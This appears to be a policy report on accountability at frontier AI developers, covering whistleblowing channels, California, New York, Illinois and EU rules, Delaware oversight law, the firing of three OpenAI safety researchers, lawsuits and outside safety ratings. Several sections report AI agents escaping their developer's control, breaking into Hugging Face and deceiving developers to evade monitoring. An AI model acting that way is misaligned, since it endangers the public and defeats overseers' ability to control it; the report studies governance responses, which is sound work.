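AIWI says Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system works. Publishing the number of reports would be a start, though a year with no reports could mean either that nobody broke the rules or that nobody trusted the system.

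### Google's general helpline

In its public code of conduct, Google tells employees to take concerns to their manager, human resources, or its Ethics and Compliance team, which also has a helpline. The code prohibits retaliation. As of January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published an internal whistleblowing policy.

A DeepMind tester can report a concern, but outsiders cannot tell who at the lab would review it, how quickly they would reply, or whether the Launch Review forum would hear about it before approving the model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires Alphabet's audit committee to have a confidential complaints procedure, but that procedure is for accounting and auditing complaints.

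The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes survey answers from four companies that said their policies protected people who reported in good faith without being certain of a violation. These are the companies' own descriptions, and employees would need the text of the policies to know what they could rely on.

| | Anthropic, breaches of its safety policy | OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Google, general concerns | Minimum under California's SB 53 |
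|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Compliance | A manager, human resources, or Ethics and Compliance | The company decides |
| If the report accuses an executive | At least one director receives complaints about the officer | No separate route in the policy | No AI-specific rule published | The company need not share it with the accused officer or director |
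| Deadline | "Promptly" | None in the policy | None published | An update every month |
| What the reporter learns | Not covered in the Responsible Scaling Policy | When the review has ended | No AI-specific rule published | Status of the investigation and actions taken |
| When directors hear | Every quarter, or promptly if a serious report proves correct | When Compliance considers it appropriate | No AI-specific rule published | At least every quarter |

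### The anonymous channel required by California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can also report violations of the law's safety and transparency rules.

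The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. That wording seems to require sharing the reports themselves, not just a management summary. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

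Read literally, this last rule removes the duty to show the report to the accused person but does not prohibit a company from showing it. The law also does not specify who must receive or investigate the report. A company could let its general counsel run the channel and investigate complaints about the legal department, unless a court decided that this was not "reasonable".

The schedule is also too slow to stop most launches. If the tester files a report on 2 October about a model due out the following Tuesday, the company could wait until early November to update her and until the end of December to tell the directors. The quarterly reports would be more useful for noticing a pattern, such as five complaints in a year about the same team. For urgent problems, a company needs a rule requiring somebody to phone a director.

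AIWI noted that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. The company still has to follow the law and may already do so, but employees who read only the policy would not know what to expect.

It is also unclear who the channel covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the employees responsible for critical safety risks could include almost everyone working on information security, or only a small safety team. Other employees can still report violations of the law. Contractors are generally not protected, although companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in a model by attacking it. The protections also depend on an employment contract under California law, so they may not cover DeepMind's researchers in London, who would then have to rely on UK whistleblowing law.

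Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a model carries out on a person's orders would not count, even if it caused that much harm.

Employees can also report concerns directly to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and the state runs a hotline. A report may not be enough to stop a dangerous project because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken a law. But a company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, so an employee who can identify a specific breach has a stronger case than one who only thinks the model is dangerous.

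### What a reporter risks

An employee with a confidential channel, a monthly update and a sympathetic director may still keep quiet for fear of losing her job. AIWI cites figures on cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In 2021, the people behind 75% of successful cases had first reported the problem inside their company, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the commission documented.

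The figures would make internal reporters about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as external ones, but the comparison is weak because they describe different groups of people. An employer also can't easily punish someone for going to a regulator if it doesn't know who did. The figures are a reason to take care with internal channels, but they don't measure the risk at an AI company.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against the employees it covers. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the records about why it dismissed her. A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues, and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

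The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report to be protected from retaliation. A tester who sincerely misreads a chart could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law if the company fires her.

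### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI defended its decision to fire Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the previous week. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described. They did not describe the breach, but said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

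The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three researchers allegedly gave confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models and had examined the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

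Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, and denied leaking anything. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they had made their outside contacts "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs, and said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and then told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

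The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private, but this secrecy prevents anyone from testing its account. Zvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, said the company dismissed him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal. The earlier dispute is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence of what happened in October 2026.

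The damage to other employees doesn't depend on who is right. If OpenAI had announced that the three had copied a certain kind of restricted file, their colleagues would know not to do that. But "mishandling sensitive information" could include a conversation one of those colleagues had with METR last week. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next "without being told why". OpenAI could have described the prohibited conduct in general terms without discussing any individual.

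### Talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September, about three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. These evaluators can request documents, but they also need help from employees, who are often the only people who know that the important discussion took place in a different file or that the team ran the test twice.

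That employee has little formal protection. OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities such as regulators, law enforcement and legislators, and lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as possible misconduct. METR is not a public authority, and SB 53 does not list private evaluators among the people to whom employees can make a protected disclosure. If the three researchers sued under SB 53, their warnings to OpenAI's managers would probably give them a better case than their conversations with METR, provided the warnings described a danger that the law defines as catastrophic.

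OpenAI's legal protection for employees who contact METR depends mostly on what the company has authorised them to share. OpenAI cannot let everyone share everything, because details of a model's design could help competitors or hostile governments. But Korbak's account suggests that an employee whose job was to talk to METR could still be unsure which conversations the company would later object to.

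In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A workable rule would identify the topics staff can discuss freely, name someone who can approve anything else within a day, and keep a record of the approvals. The record would protect employees who had permission and give OpenAI better evidence against those who did not. OpenAI's contract with an evaluator could also require the company to tell the Safety and Security Committee whenever it removes the evaluator's main contact, and let the evaluator speak to the committee without executives present.

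The researchers addressed the letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. OpenAI's research leaders published a reply saying they agreed with the letter's recommendations and were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Safety and Security Committee has no publicly known duty to reply itself.

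## Legal duties that fall on companies, directors and officers

No law requires OpenAI's directors to answer the three researchers' letter. Most of the laws written for frontier developers apply to the company, which must assign responsibilities, publish a framework, report serious incidents, and pay a fine if it fails to do so. Directors' and officers' personal liability comes from a different body of law, most of which Delaware judges developed in cases involving a health care company, an ice cream maker and a hamburger chain.

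### The EU code's four functions

The most detailed rules on who should do what come from the European Union. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyber attacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. In the chapter on safety and security, companies that sign commit to defining who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. There are four functions:

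- **Oversight** is supervising how the company manages risk. It belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** is managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who pass parts of it down to their managers.
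- **Support and monitoring** is helping the owners, checking on them and carrying out risk assessments. It belongs to at least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance** is telling the board, or another independent body, whether all of this is adequate. It belongs to somebody like a chief audit executive, with an internal audit team or its equivalent and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

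This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. In the lighter version for smaller companies, a single director can do most of the oversight.

The ban on combining monitoring with research would complicate the choice of executive at Anthropic and OpenAI. If Jared Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he fits the ownership function well, because he helps run the research that creates the risk. But Anthropic would need a different executive for support and monitoring. At OpenAI, Saachi Jain has no disclosed research job, but she may be too junior, since the code calls for a member of the top management body. Her boss, Mia Glaese, is responsible for both research and safety. Either company may have given the function to someone it has not publicly named.

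They may also be able to depart from the rule. A company that makes all four assignments as described can presume that it has met this part of the code. A company that departs from them loses that presumption and has more to explain, but it can still argue that its arrangement suits its structure.

The board must also monitor whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety team can't test much without the same chips that researchers need to train the next model.

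The code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that a company can show compliance with the AI Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act itself binds all of them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer pays the fine, so a head of research who caused a breach by ignoring every warning would owe the Commission nothing.

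### Governance rules in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are much vaguer about internal organisation. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), but the law does not specify a committee, an officer or a separation of roles. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally.

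The clause is stronger than it looks because the company must also comply with whatever it publishes. If a company publishes a framework requiring a safety committee to review every launch, and then skips that review once, it has broken the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025), and only the attorney general can seek it. Unfortunately, the rule also rewards vagueness, because a company that never specifies who decides on a release can't break a commitment about it.

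New York almost went further. The first version of its RAISE Act required developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to a summary in the National Law Review. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, after negotiating changes with legislators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's and cut the penalties. The amendment also replaced the duty to designate senior personnel with California's sentence about "internal governance practices".

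The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a large developer to give the state the names of three contacts. The main contact is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the government, so a junior lawyer could fill the role. A requirement to designate senior personnel would have forced each company to choose somebody with authority, which is Bovens's first condition for holding anyone to account, though it would not have made anyone personally liable either.

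Illinois comes closest to restoring what New York dropped. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year from January 2028.

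The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework, risk assessments and public statements, and describe any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. A thorough auditor could ask questions whose answers outsiders have mostly had to guess, such as whether the head of safety sees the raw test results, how often the head of product has overruled her, and whether she can reach a director without going through the chief executive.

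The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read files on company premises. The law sets no fine for a finding that the head of safety has no real power, though such a finding would embarrass the company.

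The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, but no executive has to. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, and either can go to prison for wilfully certifying a false report. British banks offer an even closer model for AI companies. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the bank gives to the regulator; a similar statement for an AI company would fit on two pages. The regulator can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

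| | Governance duty | When it applies | Reports of serious incidents | Highest fine | People it singles out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the voluntary code | Four functions at named levels of the company | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Types of executive, but no names |
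| California, SB 53 | Describe and follow internal governance practices | Since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Describe "in detail" and follow internal governance practices | From January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Three contacts |
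| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California's, plus a yearly audit | Disclosure statement from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Three contacts; the audit covers senior staff's powers |

The state fines are all small relative to a large developer's revenue. For the smallest company in this group, with $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that amount. New York and Illinois also bar private citizens from suing under these laws, so enforcement there depends on whether a public official decides to act.

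### Delaware's duty of oversight

Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors for failing to oversee it. The rule takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He also said such claims were possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

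Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the rule in 2006. A shareholder can win by showing that the directors made no effort to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. In both cases, the directors must have known that they were failing in their duty, so even serious carelessness is not enough. If directors read a report of bad test results, order a fix and trust a manager's mistaken assurance that it worked, they are not liable under this rule.

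*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the case most worth reading for directors of an AI company. In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes contained no record of anyone telling the directors. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule about which reports had to reach it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a company whose survival depended on safe food, and let the case proceed. The parties later settled for $60 million.

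A frontier developer would struggle to argue that safety is less central to its business than clean equipment was to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees on safety, so part of the criticism of Blue Bell doesn't apply to them. But the other half of the rule covers directors who ignore warnings, and every report that reaches the committee is evidence of what its members knew. Directors can't avoid liability by refusing reports, because having no reporting system is also a breach.

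In January 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, extended the duty to officers in a case against David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders accused Fairhurst of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and of harassing staff himself. Laster held that officers must also gather information and report problems upward, usually only within their own area, though they can't ignore a glaring danger elsewhere. On that reasoning, a head of safety who learns from a test that a safeguard has failed must tell the chief executive or the board, while a head of sales who sees the same result has a much weaker duty unless the danger is obvious.

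These suits are usually dismissed. Laster dismissed the McDonald's case on 1 March 2023, about five weeks after that ruling. The claims against the directors failed because the directors had responded to the warnings, including by firing Fairhurst. The claim against Fairhurst then failed for a procedural reason that defeats many such claims. The right to sue belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to use it. Shareholders can take over only if at least half of the directors could not judge the question fairly, typically because they would likely be found liable themselves.

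A third obstacle is that Delaware courts are far more willing to blame directors for tolerating illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 a judge dismissed a shareholder suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to get into US government agencies. The shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. But the company had committees responsible for cybersecurity, and the shareholders could not identify any law the company had broken.

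SB 53 may change this for AI companies. A developer that ignores its own safety framework now probably breaks the law, whereas before 2026 it only broke a promise. Directors who know about it therefore look more like directors who tolerate illegal conduct, which could matter more than the $1 million fine. Delaware's courts have not yet tested this idea, and Delaware cases would not apply directly to Microsoft or SpaceX, which are incorporated in Washington state and Texas.

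### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group also have a duty to weigh a public purpose, because both companies are public benefit corporations. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can enforce this duty in court, except that at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are also enough.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold. Before the listing, the company reportedly wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. At the lower figure, 2% would be worth $30 billion. At the offering price of $83, a group now needs only about 24,100 shares to reach $2 million. A few long-serving employees together, or almost any pension fund, could probably meet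 that threshold.

OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so the 2% rule still applies. At its 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than 2%, but ordinary employees would have to organise in large numbers to reach it. The two attorneys general are more likely enforcers, through the agreements they signed with the company.

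Shareholders who qualify to sue can still gain little by doing so, because directors have so much discretion over any informed decision. Under the Delaware Code, directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by getting the balance wrong, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Charters commonly protect directors from paying damages for anything short of bad faith or disloyalty. A successful suit would therefore usually end with an order to reconsider a decision, and the directors would pay no damages. People harmed by the company's products can bring only ordinary claims for their injuries.

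### A board that ignored the reports

Suppose a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware has seven directors. Its framework bars it from selling a model unless the filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous viruses misses at most one in 200. Between January and March, the head of safety sends every director three reports, showing five, six and then nine misses. The minutes record that the board "noted" each report. Nobody asks a question, and the company starts selling the model in February. In May a customer uses the model to make a virus, and the company later pays $300 million to the people who fell ill.

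This would be an unusually strong claim for failure of oversight. The reporting system worked, so the shareholders would argue that the directors consciously ignored its reports. They can demand to see the company's records before suing, and the minutes would provide much of their evidence. The company also broke its own framework, which violated SB 53. Since all seven directors received the reports, the shareholders could argue that none of them can fairly decide whether the company should sue. Someone who had owned a single share throughout could bring the case, and any money would go to the company.

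The directors might still not pay personally. After two crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's board over its oversight of aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

The head of safety would be in a good legal position because she reported the problem upward three times. The chief executive would not be if he read her reports and sold the model anyway. If he had kept the reports from the board, the directors could say they never knew about the problem, and shareholders would have to argue that the board had no proper system for learning of it, as they did in the Blue Bell case.

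If the reports had instead gone only to a safety committee of two directors, the other five could plausibly say that they knew nothing. Those five would then be a majority able to decide whether to sue their colleagues, and shareholders would probably have to leave the decision to them. A small committee concentrates the knowledge, and with it the legal risk, in very few people.

In a claim over the public purpose, shareholders with $2 million in stock could argue that the directors never weighed public safety, since they could hardly have made an informed decision about reports they did not discuss. The shareholders would probably get no damages, but they could sue in March, before anyone fell ill, and ask a judge to stop sales until the board had considered the reports. The oversight claim is for recovering losses, so it is useful mainly after the disaster. Employees are the shareholders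 most likely to know about the reports in March, and they would have to risk their jobs to act.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first state suit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had allowed OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for concessions, including a promise that "safety will be prioritized".

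The two claims rest on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. Both are older and broader than SB 53. KQED reported that the attack fell outside SB 53, and the law's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

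The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and "Does 1-100", who are placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It does not name Sam Altman or any other executive or director. The state is suing both the company and the Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee is supposed to oversee the company.

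Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a weak environment, left out safeguards it puts in its public models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its models closely. OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June supports the allegation about missed signs, but it is much weaker evidence that the company knew its public statements were misleading.

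According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

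OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their models, which supports his point about other labs but may also be an argument for suing more companies. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

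The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the judge counted one for each of 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million misled users. The order could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could supervise OpenAI's testing for years and punish disobedience as contempt of court.

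Unlike California, Florida named an executive in its suit. The suit, filed in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT, lists Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A state can therefore try to hold an executive responsible for a product even though no AI law names him. It still has to prove what he personally did or controlled, which may be why California began with the companies. If documents in California's case show who decided to keep testing after the alarm in June, the state could try to replace some of the Doe defendants with named people.

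### The Federal Trade Commission's questions for executives

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has started seeking access to people as well as documents. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The 50-page demands covered security failures, safeguards, privacy and marketing, Asianet Newsable reported, citing Axios.

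About two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives but did not publicly name them. Asianet Newsable reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC had not confirmed whether OpenAI's leaders were among them, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. A demand for testimony is a step in an investigation, and the agency has not accused any Anthropic executive of breaking the law. It may want to question people simply because they know how the safeguards work.

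Testimony could still fill some gaps in the public record. An investigator can ask the Responsible Scaling Officer under oath whether he and Dario Amodei have ever disagreed about a release and, if so, what happened next.

The FTC can also bring a case against an executive who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. It did so after a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, exposed the details of about 2.5 million people. The 2023 order bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, by name. If he takes a senior post at another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a security programme. A similar order against a safety executive at an AI lab would still apply if they moved to another lab, as these executives often do.

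## How outside assessors judge these arrangements

Most outside assessors of AI companies cannot compel executives to testify, as FTC investigators can, so they rely on what the companies publish, report in surveys or agree to show them. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, grade the companies mostly from documents. METR, which examined the attack on Hugging Face, has also had inside access. The three organisations measure different things, so a company can do well with one and badly with another.

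### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

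The "governance and accountability" domain has four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. A separate domain, safety frameworks, covers who owns a risk and who oversees that person. Readers may therefore learn more from a company's governance grade about how it handles whistleblowing than about who can stop a release.

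Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel also considered companies' conduct where it could. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and for checking that their whistleblowing systems work.

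The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The experts also received an old description of Anthropic's trust, from the summer 2025 edition, written before Jay Kreps left the board. The grades predate the Hugging Face attack, the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, the dismissal of the three researchers and the special share for Anthropic's founders.

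One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, whose general counsel received OpenAI's subpoena in 2025. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but many readers would want to know about this one. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and not every expert graded every domain, outsiders can't check whether her grades affected the results.

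### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI assesses only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of its method and scores 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a published weight, and the criteria are grouped into four dimensions that count equally. The risk governance dimension covers who makes decisions and who advises and challenges the decision-makers, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

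The 12 companies scored low on risk governance. Anthropic came first with 49%, and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, which earned it 75% on that criterion. Three companies, including Microsoft, got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median for the criterion was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

A company that adopted the best provision any competitor had published for each governance criterion would score 75% on governance. Doing the same in the other three dimensions would produce scores between 39% and 54%. Governance is therefore where companies could improve most by copying existing provisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because other industries set governance precedents long ago, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

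| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, governance | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 21% | 15% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 25% |
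| xAI | F | F | D | 16% | 16% |

The SaferAI columns cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the commitment to pause. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026. It discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on risk governance with 38%.

### Credit for a promise

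xAI fared very differently under the two methods. The AI Safety Index's expert panel failed it on governance, while SaferAI scored it slightly above Google DeepMind.

Much of the difference comes from what SaferAI counts. xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues mention this failure to follow through, but they score the framework's text at face value, so a commitment earns the same credit whether or not the company keeps it. They also note that an early draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published the following month, left them out.

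The same caution applies to the leader, Anthropic. It scored 75% for its risk officer because it described the post clearly. The score is not evidence that the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused a release, and it does not reflect how much other work the officer does.

The method can also be too harsh. A company with careful internal procedures but a vague public document will score badly. Google may be an example, since *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the newer governance section for being thin. Stelling and colleagues answer that companies ought to publish their procedures anyway. That seems right for a framework that regulators and customers are supposed to rely on, but it means the score measures commitments, and readers often assume it measures safety.

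The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in its winter edition that its experts saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Grades based on documents can reveal that gap only when a broken promise becomes public, as happened with Grok 4.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has had access that the graders lacked. In early 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether the companies might lose control of AI agents they used internally. Most of METR's later published reviews concern Anthropic.

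In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, which covers the danger that models could take over AI development and speed it up too much for people to manage. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. It then published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This is a modest form of accountability in Bovens's sense, because an outside body asked for a better explanation and the company prepared to give one.

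Anthropic had little obligation to invite this. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of its policy, released in February, required outside review of a Risk Report only if both the model was "highly capable", which the company defined very strictly, and the public version of the report was "significantly redacted". A third party also has to check every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which is closer to an audit of governance than anything METR has published.

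Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) needed a longer argument in its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If the second claim is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the company's tests would have detected such misalignment.

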